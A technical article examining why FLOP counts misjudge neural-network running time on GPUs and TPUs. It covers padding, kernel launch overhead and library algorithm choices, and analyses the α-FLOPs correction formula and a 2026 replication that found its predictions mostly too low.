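Knowing where the steps are helps in choosing how far to prune each layer. Yu and colleagues took networks that other researchers had pruned, timed each layer at every width, and moved the widths to the right-hand edges of steps, narrowing some layers and widening others. One pruned version of VGG-16 needed 67.0 million FLOP per image and took 2.50 milliseconds on the Titan V, while their rearranged version needed 104.1 million and took 2.05 milliseconds, with almost the same accuracy (92.9 percent against 93.1). In all five such comparisons on that GPU, the faster network had the higher FLOP count, and the time fell by 11 to 18 percent. A chip with a different number of core groups has its steps at different widths, so the best widths have to be found again by timing.

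### Padding on TPUs

A TPU has larger blocks than a GPU because of the shape of its hardware. According to Google, the matrix unit, the chip's grid of multiply-add circuits, multiplies an 8×128 chunk of inputs by a 128×128 chunk of weights in eight clock cycles. Few matrices divide exactly into such chunks, so XLA, the compiler that turns a network into instructions for the chip, fills the gaps with zeros, called padding. The circuits multiply these zeros like any other number. XLA pads a matrix 129 numbers wide to a width of 256, so nearly half of the padded matrix is zeros.

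Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU performance guide* warns that padding takes extra memory as well as time, and can make a program run out of memory. To avoid padding, it recommends either a batch size that is a multiple of 64 with a layer width that is a multiple of 128, or a batch size that is a multiple of 1,024 with a width that is a multiple of 8. These batch sizes are totals for a device with eight cores, each of which receives an eighth of the batch. Google Cloud's older advice, in *Introduction to Cloud TPU*, was to make either the batch size or the width a multiple of 128, since the compiler would otherwise pad one of them to 128.

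Padding also affects the TPU's vector unit, which handles simpler steps such as adding two arrays number by number. According to *Writing TPU kernels with Pallas*, in the manual for Google's numerical library JAX, adding two single numbers takes as long as adding two 8×128 arrays, a total of 1,024 additions.

Grid size is a compromise, and chip designers have chosen differently over the years. For Google's training chips, Norrie and Patil (2020) compared one 256×256 grid with four 128×128 grids and sixteen 64×64 grids, all with the same total number of multipliers. The four medium grids reached about 1.6 times the utilisation of the single large one, and the sixteen small ones only about 1.7 times. Google built those chips with 128×128 grids. From the TPU v6e onward, including the current Ironwood chip, it has used 256×256 grids, which do four times as many operations per cycle as 128×128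 grids but need matrices twice as large in each direction to fill them.

Some language models use dimensions too small to fill Ironwood's new grid. Attention layers divide the numbers that describe each token among several "heads", which work separately, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head gets. Llama 3 8B, a widely used open model, has a head dimension of 128, half the width of the grid, according to *Tile padding*, an entry in the glossary of the consultancy SemiAnalysis. On Ironwood, a head dimension of 128 limits utilisation in the attention multiplications to 50 percent, and one of 64 limits it to 25 percent, according to SemiAnalysis' *Matrix Multiply Unit*. Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues, in *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, report a loss of 50 percent or more in practice for one of the main products in attention. The same models lose almost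 nothing on Nvidia's H100 and B200, whose matrix circuits work on smaller pieces. A head dimension can therefore halve the speed of some steps on one maker's chips and barely affect speed on another's, although the FLOP count is the same on both.

### How TPU utilisation rises with batch size and width

Wang, Wei and Brooks (2019), in *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning*, measured how a network's shape affects the fraction of a TPU's peak speed it reaches. They wrote a program that generates networks of specified shapes and trained thousands of them on a TPU v2 board with eight cores and a peak of 180 trillion FLOP/s. The networks with only dense layers had 4 to 128 layers, 32 to 8,192 outputs per layer, and batches of 64 to 16,384 examples.

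Utilisation rose with batch size and layer width for all the kinds of network tested: dense, convolutional and recurrent (an older design for text and speech). Adding layers made little difference, because the chip runs layers one after another, so a deeper network adds no work that can be done at the same time. On the eight cores, dense networks needed batches of at least about 16,000 to pass half of the peak speed, and the best reached 62 percent. On a single core the best reached 100 percent. Each of the eight cores trains on its own share of the batch, and then the cores combine their results, which takes as long for a small batch as for a large one. Some dense networks with batches under 512 trained faster on one core than on eight.

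Padding can account for only part of this rise. Wang and colleagues doubled the batch size and the layer width from one setting to the next, so nearly all their sizes fitted the chunks and skipped over the steps. Even the smallest batch, 64, gave each core exactly 8 examples, and only layers narrower than 128 left part of the grid empty. Most of the rise probably comes from memory traffic and from the time the cores spend combining results. The evidence for memory traffic is in Wang and colleagues' roofline charts, which show large batches moving dense networks from memory-bound to compute-bound.

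The study also found that networks with large batches tended to do better on the TPU and those with small batches on Nvidia's V100 GPU. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the two chips divide work. The GPU schedules threads in bundles of 32 and can do useful work on a small matrix, while the TPU's large grid works well only if the matrices fill it.

### The operations that the library executes

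A FLOP count is based on the textbook procedure for a layer, but the software library that runs the layer may use a different one. Radu and colleagues describe two common methods for convolutions. Direct convolution slides the kernel across the grid in nested loops, which needs little extra memory but is slow. The other method copies the patch of input under each kernel position into a column of one large matrix, writes the weights into the rows of another, and multiplies the two. It runs fast on well-tuned matrix routines, but for a 3×3 kernel it takes almost ten times as much memory, because neighbouring patches overlap and the program stores the same input numbers repeatedly. Both methods have the same FLOP count, which leaves out the copying. In the 96-channel layer on the Mali GPU, preparing the matrices took about 46 million arithmetic instructions, 5 percent as many as the multiplication.

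Padding makes the executed arithmetic larger than the nominal count, but Winograd convolution, which several libraries offer for small kernels, makes it smaller. For a 3×3 kernel, it computes a 2×2 patch of outputs with 16 multiplications per pair of input and output channels, where the direct method takes 36, but it needs extra additions before and after the multiplications.

Fewer operations don't guarantee a shorter time, either. Strassen's 1969 algorithm saves one multiplication in eight each time it splits a pair of matrices into quarters, but its extra additions and memory traffic outweigh the saving unless the matrices are large.

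Libraries choose among methods by built-in rules, and the rules can choose badly for unusual sizes. Radu and colleagues tested TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, on the same Mali GPU. It used matrix multiplication for most widths of one ResNet-50 layer but direct convolution for some, and across the network such choices made layers up to 13 times slower. In the direct mode of Arm's library, a layer with 91 channels took 18 percent longer than one with 90, and with 92 channels the time fell almost to its earlier level, although the number of executed instructions grew by only about 1 percent per channel. The library had divided the work into packages of a different shape at each width, which users cannot control. Removing a single channel slowed most ResNet-50 layers in this mode, in the worst case to a fifth of their original speed. The researchers conclude that Arm had tuned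 the library for the standard layer sizes of popular networks. Both results come from 2019 versions of the software, so the numbers are probably out of date. The dependence on hidden rules is harder to fix, because a pruned or unusual network can always have a layer size that nobody tuned for.

### The cost of launching work

In a framework such as PyTorch, the CPU goes through the network and launches each operation on the GPU. The CPU can work ahead while the GPU calculates, so when operations are large, launching them doesn't noticeably add to the running time. When they are small, the GPU finishes each one before the CPU has launched the next, and the running time depends on how fast the CPU can launch them.

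Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on several networks and seven Nvidia GPUs in *The Framework Tax*. Their main example is BERT, a 2018 language model, running in PyTorch on an RTX 8000. BERT took 13.6 milliseconds to process one text of 128 tokens and 13.4 to process four at once, which requires four times the arithmetic. It also took 13.4 milliseconds to process one text four times as long. A version of BERT with layers twice as wide, which needs roughly four times the arithmetic, took 13.4 milliseconds too. These figures are averages over 100 runs, and the differences between them are negligible in practice. The time starts to rise only when the batch is big enough that the GPU's work takes longer than launching it.

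When launching operations takes most of the running time, the number of layers predicts that time better than the number of arithmetic operations, because every layer adds launches. Funnel Transformer, a variant of BERT that shortens the text as it passes through the network, needs 42 percent fewer multiply-adds than BERT and trains 33 percent faster. But the steps that shorten the text add operations to launch, and it was slower than BERT at answering single queries. It was also slower at larger batch sizes, which launch time alone would not explain.

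This fixed launching time may also help explain a result from Yu and colleagues. They widened the layers of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image network, and fed it larger images, but kept its depth the same. Based on the speeds and times they list, the new network did almost seven times the arithmetic, yet a single image took 12.7 milliseconds instead of 12.6, and accuracy rose from 77.5 to 81.5 percent. They attribute the nearly unchanged time to cores that had been idle in the original network. A fixed launching time per layer would have the same effect, and the original network used only 0.4 percent of the GPU's peak speed, so both causes may have contributed.

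Software can reduce the time spent launching operations by compiling the whole network in advance and merging small operations into larger ones. For single inputs in 16-bit arithmetic, Fernandez and colleagues measured average speed-ups over ordinary PyTorch of 71 percent with ONNX Runtime, which does this, and 34 percent with TorchScript, a compiler for PyTorch models. For batches larger than 16, the choice of software made little difference. A faster GPU doesn't help, because it shortens the calculation but not the launch time. BERT took longer to process a single input on an A100 than on the older V100, although the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high.

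## What does α-FLOPs correct, and where does its formula come from?

The steps in running time come and go with a handful of channels. The fourteenfold gap between layers with equal FLOP counts follows a smoother pattern: the time per operation falls as the number of positions, S, grows. α-FLOPs corrects for that pattern only. Asperti and colleagues keep the usual FLOP count and multiply it by a factor α, which depends on S and on the kernel size K:

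running time = t_FLOP × α × FLOP count

α = ((S_K + β(S − S_K)) ÷ S)^γ

The factor is based on the idea that parallel hardware may speed up work along some axes of a convolution (the grid, the channels and the kernel) more than others. A plain FLOP count multiplies the sizes of the axes together, so it treats them as interchangeable.

S_K is a reference grid size, which the group describes only as a number that grows slowly with K and equals 1 for 1×1 kernels. β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much each position beyond S_K adds to the estimated time. The exponent γ bends the curve. The group found β and γ by non-linear regression, choosing the values that brought the formula's times as close as possible to the measured times for a sample of layers. The regression for 1×1 kernels gave β = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, and a separate one for all larger kernels gave β = 0.001 and γ = 0.56.

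For the 1×1 convolution over sixteen positions, the fraction in brackets is (1 + 0.02 × 15) ÷ 16, or 0.081. Raising it to the power 0.99 gives an α of 0.083, so the layer's 327.68 million FLOP become 27.3 million α-FLOPs.

When K = 1 and S = 1, the fraction is 1 and so is α, whatever β and γ are. This layer is equivalent to a dense layer, the slowest case on the T2000. The constant t_FLOP is therefore a dense layer's time per operation, about 19.5 picoseconds on that card, and α reduces this time for other layers.

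As S becomes very large, α approaches β^γ, which is 0.0208 for 1×1 kernels and 0.0209 for larger ones, or about 1/48 in both cases. This limit has a plausible physical meaning. Dividing 19.5 picoseconds by 48 gives about 0.41 picoseconds per operation, or 2.5 trillion FLOP/s, which is 70 percent of the T2000's peak. That is a credible value for the best speed the card can sustain, and both regressions produced it without using the peak speed as an input.

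The two fits approach the floor at different rates. For simplicity, the last column of this table also sets S_K to 1 for larger kernels.

| Positions (S) | α for 1×1 kernels | α for larger kernels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.083 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

Going from one position to two doubles the FLOP count. By the formula, it adds 3 percent to the running time of a 1×1 layer and 36 percent to that of a layer with a larger kernel. The formula also implies that a larger kernel takes about 2.6 times as long per operation as a 1×1 kernel on a 10×10 grid, and almost the same time on a 100×100 grid. The group also found that 1×1 kernels ran much faster on the 10×10 grid.

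Raising S_K increases the predicted running time on small grids. With S_K = 9, α for a larger kernel on a 10×10 grid is 0.26 instead of 0.080, which would more than triple the predicted time. S_K can't have grown nearly that much, because in the experiment with a fixed 10×10 grid and shrinking channels, the running time stayed roughly level as the kernel grew.

### Predictions for the four layers

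The table checks the formula on the four 1×1 layers with two predictions, both using the printed β and γ. The first sets t_FLOP so that the single-position layer takes its measured 6.39 milliseconds. The second follows the code the group released with its data. That code multiplies the result by 0.0375, a constant the paper does not explain, and, according to Barba Roque and Cruz, counts each multiply-add as one operation. If the counts are in millions and the times in milliseconds, the constant equals 37.5 picoseconds per multiply-add, close to the 39 measured for the dense layer.

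| Positions (S) | α | Prediction, scaled to first layer | Prediction, released code | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.39 ms | 6.14 ms | 6.39 ms |
| 2 | 0.513 | 3.28 ms | 3.15 ms | 3.22 ms |
| 4 | 0.269 | 1.72 ms | 1.65 ms | 1.63 ms |
| 16 | 0.083 | 0.53 ms | 0.51 ms | 0.45 ms |

The plain FLOP count predicts the same time for all four layers, so it is wrong by a factor of 14 for the last one. The corrected count is off by 14 or 18 percent for that layer, depending on the scaling.

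The paper's printed predictions also differ slightly from what its printed parameters give, perhaps partly because of rounding. Any β between 0.015 and 0.025 rounds to 0.02, and varying β over that range changes the factor for sixteen positions by up to about 6 percent in either direction.

These four layers are weak evidence for the formula's details, though, because a much cruder rule fits them better. Dividing the FLOP count by S, which amounts to counting the weights, gives 3.20, 1.60 and 0.40 milliseconds for the last three layers, all closer to the measured times than the scaled α predictions. The parameter β starts to matter on larger grids, where arithmetic takes up more of the running time.

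### Gustafson's law

Asperti and colleagues justify the formula with Gustafson's law, a rule about how much faster programs run on many processors, and they call β the parallel fraction. Gustafson proposed the law in reply to Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that large parallel machines would disappoint. If a share s of a program is serial, meaning only one processor at a time can work on it, the program can run at most 1/s times faster, however many processors share the rest.

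Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Three programs with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster than on one processor. Amdahl's formula would allow speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 for such shares.

Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed problem size, but people who get a bigger machine usually run bigger problems on it in about the same time. Gustafson therefore started from the time a program takes on a parallel machine with N processors. If the program spends a share s of that time on serial work and a share p on parallel work, a single processor would take s + p × N times as long, and this factor is the speed-up.

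For a 1×1 kernel, the numerator of α is 1 + β(S − 1), which equals (1 − β) + β × S. This has the same form as Gustafson's sum, with β in place of p and S in place of N, but S and N measure different things. N is the number of processors in the machine, while S is the number of positions in the input. The T2000 had 1,024 cores in every run, so N did not change when the group raised S from 1 to 16.

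β also ends up with nearly the opposite of its stated meaning. Gustafson's sum is a speed-up, so a larger value is better, but in α it is a cost, so a larger value is worse. If β is 1, as for a layer whose work is entirely parallel, α is 1 at every size and sixteen positions take sixteen times as long as one. If β is 0, α is 1/S and sixteen positions take no longer than one. A layer would then gain the most from parallel hardware when none of its work is parallel. Taken literally, the fitted value of 0.02 would mean that only 2 percent of a 1×1 convolution can run in parallel, even though the GPU can compute every output independently of the others.

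The formula makes sense if β is instead the share of a single position's running time that grows as the layer gains positions. Gustafson offers some support for this reading. He observed that the parallel part of a program grows with the size of the problem, while start-up, program loading and input/output take about the same time. If so, 98 percent of a dense layer's time on the T2000 is fixed, and a layer with more positions spreads that time over more arithmetic. Gustafson's law doesn't explain what takes up the fixed time or predict how long it is.

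### Reading time plus arithmetic time

The cost of reading the weights from memory is an obvious candidate, and it leads to the same formula. The derivation that follows is not in the 2021 paper. It assumes that the GPU reads every weight of a 1×1 layer from main memory once and does the arithmetic separately, so that the two times add up. Let r be the time to read one weight and a the time to do one multiply-add with it. A layer with n weights uses each of them once per position, so

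running time = n × (r + a × S)

The layer needs 2 × n × S operations, which makes the time per operation (r + a × S) ÷ (2 × S). For a single position it is (r + a) ÷ 2. The factor α is the first of these divided by the second:

α = (r + a × S) ÷ ((r + a) × S)

Now let β stand for a ÷ (r + a), the share of arithmetic in the time for a single position. Then r ÷ (r + a) is 1 − β, and the expression becomes

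α = (1 + β(S − 1)) ÷ S

This is the formula for K = 1 with γ = 1, and the regression gave a γ of 0.99.

The T2000's specifications also predict β. At the rated bandwidth, reading a four-byte weight takes 31.25 picoseconds, and at peak speed a multiply-add takes 0.57 picoseconds. β should therefore be 0.57 ÷ (31.25 + 0.57), or about 0.018, compared with the fitted value of 0.02. Real chips fall short of both rated speeds, but β depends only on the ratio of the two, so equal percentage shortfalls cancel out.

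The agreement is good for a prediction with no adjustable parameters, but the fitted value has only one significant digit, and the group did not publish the range of layers used in the regression. The assumption that the two times should be added together is also doubtful, because chips can usually calculate while they fetch data. If the two times overlap completely, α is 1/S up to about 55 positions and stays at about 1/55 beyond that.

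The measured times of the four layers are closer to complete overlap. With γ = 1, each of the three larger layers implies a β of 0.007 or 0.008, less than half the predicted value. Subtracting a fixed start-up time of about 0.056 milliseconds, estimated from those times, brings β down to roughly zero, as complete overlap would predict at these sizes. The floor is a safer point of comparison because α ends at about 0.018 on very large grids whether the times add up or overlap, since the arithmetic takes nearly all the time there. The agreement between 0.018 and 0.02 therefore supports the explanation of the floor more than the exact shape of the curve above it.

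### Why larger kernels need another explanation

This derivation does not depend on kernel size. A K×K layer has K² times as many weights as a 1×1 layer with the same channels, but the GPU still uses each weight once per position, so reading and arithmetic both grow by a factor of K² and α stays the same. The values for 1×1 kernels should therefore work for all kernels, with S_K equal to 1 throughout. However, the second regression gave a β twenty times smaller and an exponent near one half.

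The values of β and the exponent probably have no separate physical meaning. With an exponent of 1, a β of 0.001 would let α fall to 1/1,000, which would require the T2000 to run at about fifteen times its peak speed. The exponent of 0.56 raises that minimum to 1/48. It also makes α decline more gently, so a layer with a larger kernel gains less from each added position than the weights alone would imply.

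The software is the most likely reason for the gentler decline. For larger kernels, Nvidia's cuDNN library can use matrix multiplication, the Winograd method or the fast Fourier transform, which converts the grid and the kernel into a form where convolution becomes multiplication of matching numbers.

According to *When deep learning models on GPU can be accelerated by taking advantage* (2020), cuDNN's choice of method depends on the input, the filter, the batch size and the data format. In the paper's VGG-16 example, cuDNN uses the Fourier method for inputs of 58×58 positions or fewer with batches larger than 32.

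Nvidia does not publish the rules for that choice, so a chip's specifications alone can't give a β for larger kernels. The tool *perf4sight* (2021), which estimates the memory and time needed to train image networks on small GPUs, also can't determine in advance which algorithm cuDNN will use for a given layer. It therefore calculates the expected memory use and number of operations for all three and feeds the results to a statistical model.

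Asperti and colleagues fitted one smooth curve to all kernels larger than 1×1. If the library used different algorithms for different layers in their sample, the curve averages the running times of those algorithms, weighted by how often each one occurred. A different sample of layers or a new version of the library could then give different values of β and γ on the same GPU.

### Batch size as another axis

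If batch size acts as one more spatial axis, as the group proposes, the formula also predicts running time for batches. With the fitted values for 1×1 kernels, a dense layer should take 1.67 times as long for 32 inputs as for one, although the FLOP count is 32 times as high.

The derivation from reading and arithmetic supports this. Since all inputs in a batch share the weights, S in the formula should become the number of positions times the batch size, so the correction matters most for small batches. According to the formula, two 1×1 layers with equal FLOP counts can differ in running time by a factor of up to 48 for single inputs. For batches of 128, even a dense layer has an α of 0.029, and the largest possible difference is a factor of 1.4. The plain FLOP count should therefore have a much smaller error for 1×1 and dense layers run in large batches.

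The group's measurements jump between batches of 32 and 33 inputs, where the formula predicts an increase of only about 1 percent. The hardware could be the cause, because Nvidia's GPUs schedule threads in bundles of 32.

It could also come from the way the group ran the layers. According to Posit's manual for the neural-network library Keras, the function that runs a trained network splits its inputs into batches of 32 by default. A request for 33 inputs would then run as a batch of 32 followed by a batch of one, and the GPU would read all the weights twice. For the dense layer with 12,800 inputs and outputs, the second reading would add about 5 milliseconds to a running time of 5 to 8 milliseconds.

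That explanation is a conjecture, because the group did not name its software library. Repeating the test with a different batch setting would show whether the software or the GPU causes the jump. If the jump moved to the new setting, the software would be the cause, and the running time of a batch of 33 would have little to do with the GPU.

### The limits that the group acknowledges

Asperti and colleagues do not apply the formula to depthwise convolutions, which are common in networks for phones because their FLOP counts are low. In *Constructing Fast Network through Deconstruction of Convolution* (2018), Jeon and Kim found that a 1×1 convolution ran faster than a 3×3 depthwise one despite needing many more operations. They attributed this to the scattered memory access of depthwise layers.

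A roofline estimate for the T2000 shows why a factor that falls with S would not work for depthwise layers. At each position, a 3×3 depthwise layer does 18 operations per channel and moves one input number and one output number, eight bytes in all. Its operational intensity is therefore at most 2.25 operations per byte, however large the grid, while the T2000's machine balance is about 27. Unless the inputs and outputs stay in the cache, such a layer can't exceed about a twelfth of the card's peak speed.

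The formula also has no term for the number of channels, so two layers with the same grid and kernel size get the same α whether they have 10 channels or 10,000. This causes little error for wide 1×1 layers, because the weights dominate the memory traffic on small grids and the arithmetic dominates on large ones. In narrow layers on large grids, the inputs and outputs matter more.

A 1×1 layer with C input channels, C output channels and four-byte values does 2 × C² operations at each position and moves 8 × C bytes. On the T2000, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic if C is below about 110. A layer with 50 channels would need at least 0.63 picoseconds per operation just to move its inputs and outputs, so its α could not fall below about 1/31, well above the 1/48 that the formula allows.

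Another limit is that β and γ are specific to a device, so using α-FLOPs on another GPU requires timing a sample of layers there and repeating the regression. The corrected count therefore loses the hardware independence that made plain FLOPs attractive to the Green AI movement. The group reports that the parameters varied little between devices, but calls the study preliminary.

If β is the share of arithmetic in a dense layer's running time, it should be similar on GPUs with similar machine balance, as GPUs of the same kind and period often have. NVIDIA's 2019 line card covers fourteen laptop GPUs, from the P500 with 256 cores to the RTX 5000 with 3,072. The same calculation as for the T2000, with four-byte numbers, gives values of β from 0.013 for the P5200 to 0.032 for the P600. The cards' peak speeds differ by a factor of more than twelve, but their predicted β differs by a factor of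 only about 2.5. A small study of such cards could easily suggest that the parameters carry over from one GPU to another.

Data-centre chips have a much higher machine balance. Google gives 240 operations per byte for the TPU v5e and 298 for the H100, from which the derivation predicts a β of about 0.004 and 0.003, respectively. If that is right, the discount for a 1×1 layer on a large grid would be about 240-fold on the TPU and 300-fold on the H100. Using the T2000's parameters on these chips would then also put the floor of α five or six times too high.

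## Does α-FLOPs still predict running time on newer hardware?

Barba Roque and Cruz tested α-FLOPs on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop card from 2022, after refitting the parameters that Asperti and colleagues had fitted to a laptop GPU. They presented the result in June 2026, in a software-engineering conference's track for replications and negative results. Like Asperti's group in 2021, they found that layers with equal FLOP counts take unequal times, and that a GPU generally handles extra positions more efficiently than larger kernels. But the refitted formula predicted running time well in only a couple of their seven experiments, and in the others it mostly gave times that were far too short.

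NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 82.6 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, 24 times the peak speed of the T2000. Its memory bandwidth is 1,008 gigabytes per second, only eight times that of the T2000, so the machine balance rises from 27 to 82 operations per byte. The on-chip cache is 72 megabytes, compared with 1 megabyte on the T2000.

Barba Roque and Cruz's layers ran about ten times as fast as those of 2021. This speedup is much closer to the ratio of the cards' memory bandwidths than to the ratio of their peak speeds, which suggests that memory bandwidth limits many of the layers on both cards. Barba Roque and Cruz credit the newer hardware in general, and mention TF32, a number format with fewer digits that can speed up AI programs three- to fourfold. TF32 probably added little on this card, because NVIDIA lists the same peak of 82.6 trillion FLOP/s for it as for ordinary 32-bit numbers,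 except when many of the weights are zero.

### Rebuilding the method of 2021

Asperti and colleagues published their timings and some code for the formula. They did not publish the program that timed the layers, the regression code or the sample of layers used in the regression, and they did not name their software library or its version.

Barba Roque and Cruz had to fill these gaps with their own choices. They ran the layers in current versions of PyTorch and CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs. They fitted the regressions with curve_fit from the Python library SciPy. There are too many combinations of grid, kernel and channels to time them all, so they sampled from ranges based on the seven experiments they wanted to repeat. They fitted one regression for 1×1 kernels and another for kernels from 2×2 to 14×14.

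Barba Roque and Cruz also used the regression to refit the unexplained constant 0.0375 in the released code, along with β and γ. They worry that this extra freedom let the formula match the sample's average time while hiding its errors on particular layers.

Refitting the constant was probably right, though, because 0.0375 looks like a dense layer's time per multiply-add on the T2000, and that time depends on the card.

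| GPU | Kernels | β | γ | Constant | Limit of α on very large grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2000 | 1×1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0375 | 1/48 |
| T2000 | larger | 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.0375 | 1/48 |
| RTX 4090 | 1×1 | 0.0097 | 1.18 | 0.0055 | 1/234 |
| RTX 4090 | larger | 0.0079 | 1.06 | 0.0040 | 1/171 |

If β is the share of a dense layer's running time spent on arithmetic, we can estimate it from the RTX 4090's specifications. Reading a four-byte weight takes 3.97 picoseconds at the rated bandwidth and a multiply-add takes 0.024 at peak speed, so β should be about 0.006, a third of the 0.018 predicted for the T2000. The fitted β for 1×1 kernels fell by only half. The large cache may be one reason, because it can hold the weights of a 1×1 layer with up to about 4,300 input and output channels each, and reading weights from the cache takes less time than the calculation assumes.

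The exponent makes the comparison less clear. With γ = 1.18, the limit of α is 1/234, well below the 1/165 predicted from the specifications, although the fitted β is above its predicted value. The limit for larger kernels, 1/171, is close to 1/165. That may be luck, because the same fit later gave poor predictions.

### The seven experiments

In three of the experiments, the FLOP count stayed constant while the shape of the layer changed, and in the other four it grew. Barba Roque and Cruz report the formula's root-mean-square error as a percentage of the range between the shortest and longest measured times. For comparison, guessing the average time for every layer on a curve would give an error of at most 50 percent on this scale, and about 29 percent if the times were evenly spread.

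| Experiment | What changed | How the formula did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1×1 layers, with channels traded for positions | Error of 2.4 to 13 percent |
| B | Kernel grew and grid shrank | Error of about 47 percent, right shape but wrong scale |
| C | Kernel grew and number of channels shrank | Too low throughout |
| D | Width of the grid grew | Error of 39 to 56 percent, about half the measured time |
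| E | Number of output channels grew | Error of 19 to 64 percent, too low, worst for small layers |
| F | Number of output channels grew, 1×1 kernels | Error of 48 to 82 percent, predictions close to zero |
| G | Number of input channels grew, with 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 kernels | Generally too low for 3×3 and 5×5 |

The formula worked for Experiment A, which produced the fourteenfold gap in 2021. Its predictions were within about 5 percent of the measured times. The 13 percent error is small in absolute terms, at most 0.04 milliseconds on a curve that spans only a few tenths of a millisecond. The refitted formula predicts that a dense layer on the RTX 4090 takes 22 times as long as a 1×1 convolution with the same FLOP count and sixteen positions. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, since the formula slightly overestimated times for small grids and slightly underestimated them for large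 ones. Still, FLOP counts seem to be more misleading for these layers on the RTX 4090 than they were on the T2000.

In experiment B the running time rose roughly with the square of the kernel size, as it had in 2021. On the T2000, repeatedly reading the weights from main memory could have caused such a curve. That can't be the whole cause on the RTX 4090, because the time still rose even though the weights of a 30×30 kernel with 100 channels take up 36 megabytes and easily fit in the cache.

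The running time of layers with 150 channels rose to 0.69 milliseconds at a kernel size of 19 and then dropped to 0.44, a fall of 36 percent (Barba Roque and Cruz write 47). It then rose again but stayed below the curve for 100 channels, even though a layer with 150 channels needs 2.25 times as many FLOP. Asperti and colleagues saw no such drop on the T2000. A plausible cause is a change of algorithm inside Nvidia's cuDNN library. Even at its slowest point, the 150-channel layer used only about 7 percent of the card's peak speed, so a better algorithm could have made it much faster.

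Experiment B does not hold the FLOP count exactly constant, because the side of the grid is 300 divided by the kernel size, rounded to a whole number. For a 26×26 kernel, rounding adds about 8 percent to the count, which is much too little to explain the rise in running time.

Experiment C gave the least orderly results. In 2021, running time stayed roughly constant as kernels grew and channels shrank, and layers with higher FLOP counts always took longer. On the RTX 4090, the layers with the highest counts were the slowest when kernels were small, but layers with lower counts took longer when kernels were larger.

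### What happened when they timed every size

For the four experiments with growing FLOP counts, Barba Roque and Cruz first timed only as many sizes as the 2021 group had, for example every twentieth grid width. Then they timed every size in the range, including 650 grid widths in experiment D and 1,000 input channel counts in experiment G. The coarse measurements mostly resembled the 2021 curves, but the fine ones showed jumps, oscillations and separate bands of fast and slow layers.

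Random variation in the timings is too small to explain these patterns. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the repeated timings, was at most a thousandth of the timings.

As the number of output channels grew in experiment E, the largest jumps came at 101, 192, 257, 385 and 513 channels. Yu and colleagues explain such jumps by the way a GPU processes output channels in waves, with one channel per group of cores. The RTX 4090 has 128 groups, so a new wave should start at 129, 257, 385 and 513 channels. Three of the observed jumps match this prediction, but those at 101 and 192 need another explanation.

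Within each step, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17 to 20 percent faster than the rest. A coarse sample can miss this difference. If the sampled channel counts are 20 apart, either all of them are multiples of four or none are.

The jumps along the width of the grid (experiment D) came at 164, 246, 328 and 492 positions, all multiples of 82. On a grid 100 positions high, these are the widths at which the total number of positions first exceeds 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 times the card's 16,384 cores. This suggests that waves of threads cause these jumps too, but it is only a guess from the numbers.

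Experiment G gave the most erratic results. On a 10×10 grid, 5×5 convolutions with more than about 400 input channels ran at several distinct speed levels, and neighbouring sizes could fall on different levels. The time for 3×3 kernels dropped abruptly at around 480 input channels. No smooth formula could reproduce these jumps with any choice of parameters.

Asperti and colleagues might have found the same variation on the T2000 if they had timed every size. Even their coarse measurements show steps in running time as output channels increase, and a jump at a grid width of 420. Barba Roque and Cruz say they can't tell whether the newer card introduced the variation or the coarse sampling in 2021 missed it.

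### Why the predictions came out too low

Barba Roque and Cruz say the formula's main flaw is that it ignores the number of channels. That number mattered more on the RTX 4090 than on the T2000.

The roofline model gives a reason to expect this. On the T2000, moving the inputs and outputs of a 1×1 layer takes longer than the arithmetic if the layer has fewer than about 110 channels. With the RTX 4090's machine balance, that threshold rises to about 330, unless the data stays in the cache. The formula then underestimates the running time of many more layers.

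But steps and bands can't account for most of the error. The band effect is at most 20 percent, while the predictions in experiment D were about half the measured times. Experiment F also raises a problem for an explanation based only on channels. When the grid and input channels are fixed, the formula predicts a time proportional to the number of output channels. The measured times did rise roughly in a straight line, apart from some jumps, so the prediction was wrong mainly in its slope. A faulty regression could cause that as easily as a missing channel term.

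They also suggest that the formula might "lose resolution" when times are short, but this seems mistaken, because α is a pure number that depends on S and K, and the refitted constant sets the scale of the times. If every layer ran exactly ten times as fast, the constant would shrink to a tenth of its value and the fit would be as good as before.

Their other explanation is that their regression differed from the one in 2021, and the fitted values do suggest a problem. Asperti and colleagues limit γ to at most 1, but both values on the RTX 4090 are higher. With γ = 1.18, the formula predicts that a 1×1 layer takes 28 percent less time over 18 positions than over one, although it does 18 times as much arithmetic. Even 100 positions would take slightly less time than one. A γ above 1 makes the curve too steep, which would make the predicted times too long on small grids and too short on large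 ones. Barba Roque and Cruz found that pattern in experiment A, where the errors happened to be small.

The way curve_fit measures error may also matter. By default it minimises the sum of squared absolute errors, here presumably in milliseconds. A 10 percent error on a layer that takes 10 milliseconds then counts a hundred times as much as a 100 percent error on a layer that takes 0.1 milliseconds. The slowest layers in the sample therefore largely determine the parameters, and even large relative errors on the fast layers barely affect the fit. This would be consistent with experiment E, where the predictions were worse for small layers than for large ones. Fitting relative errors, or the logarithms of the times, would treat fast and slow layers alike.

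The regression used kernels up to 14×14, while experiment B went well beyond 19×19, so the formula also had to extrapolate for many of the layers it was tested on.

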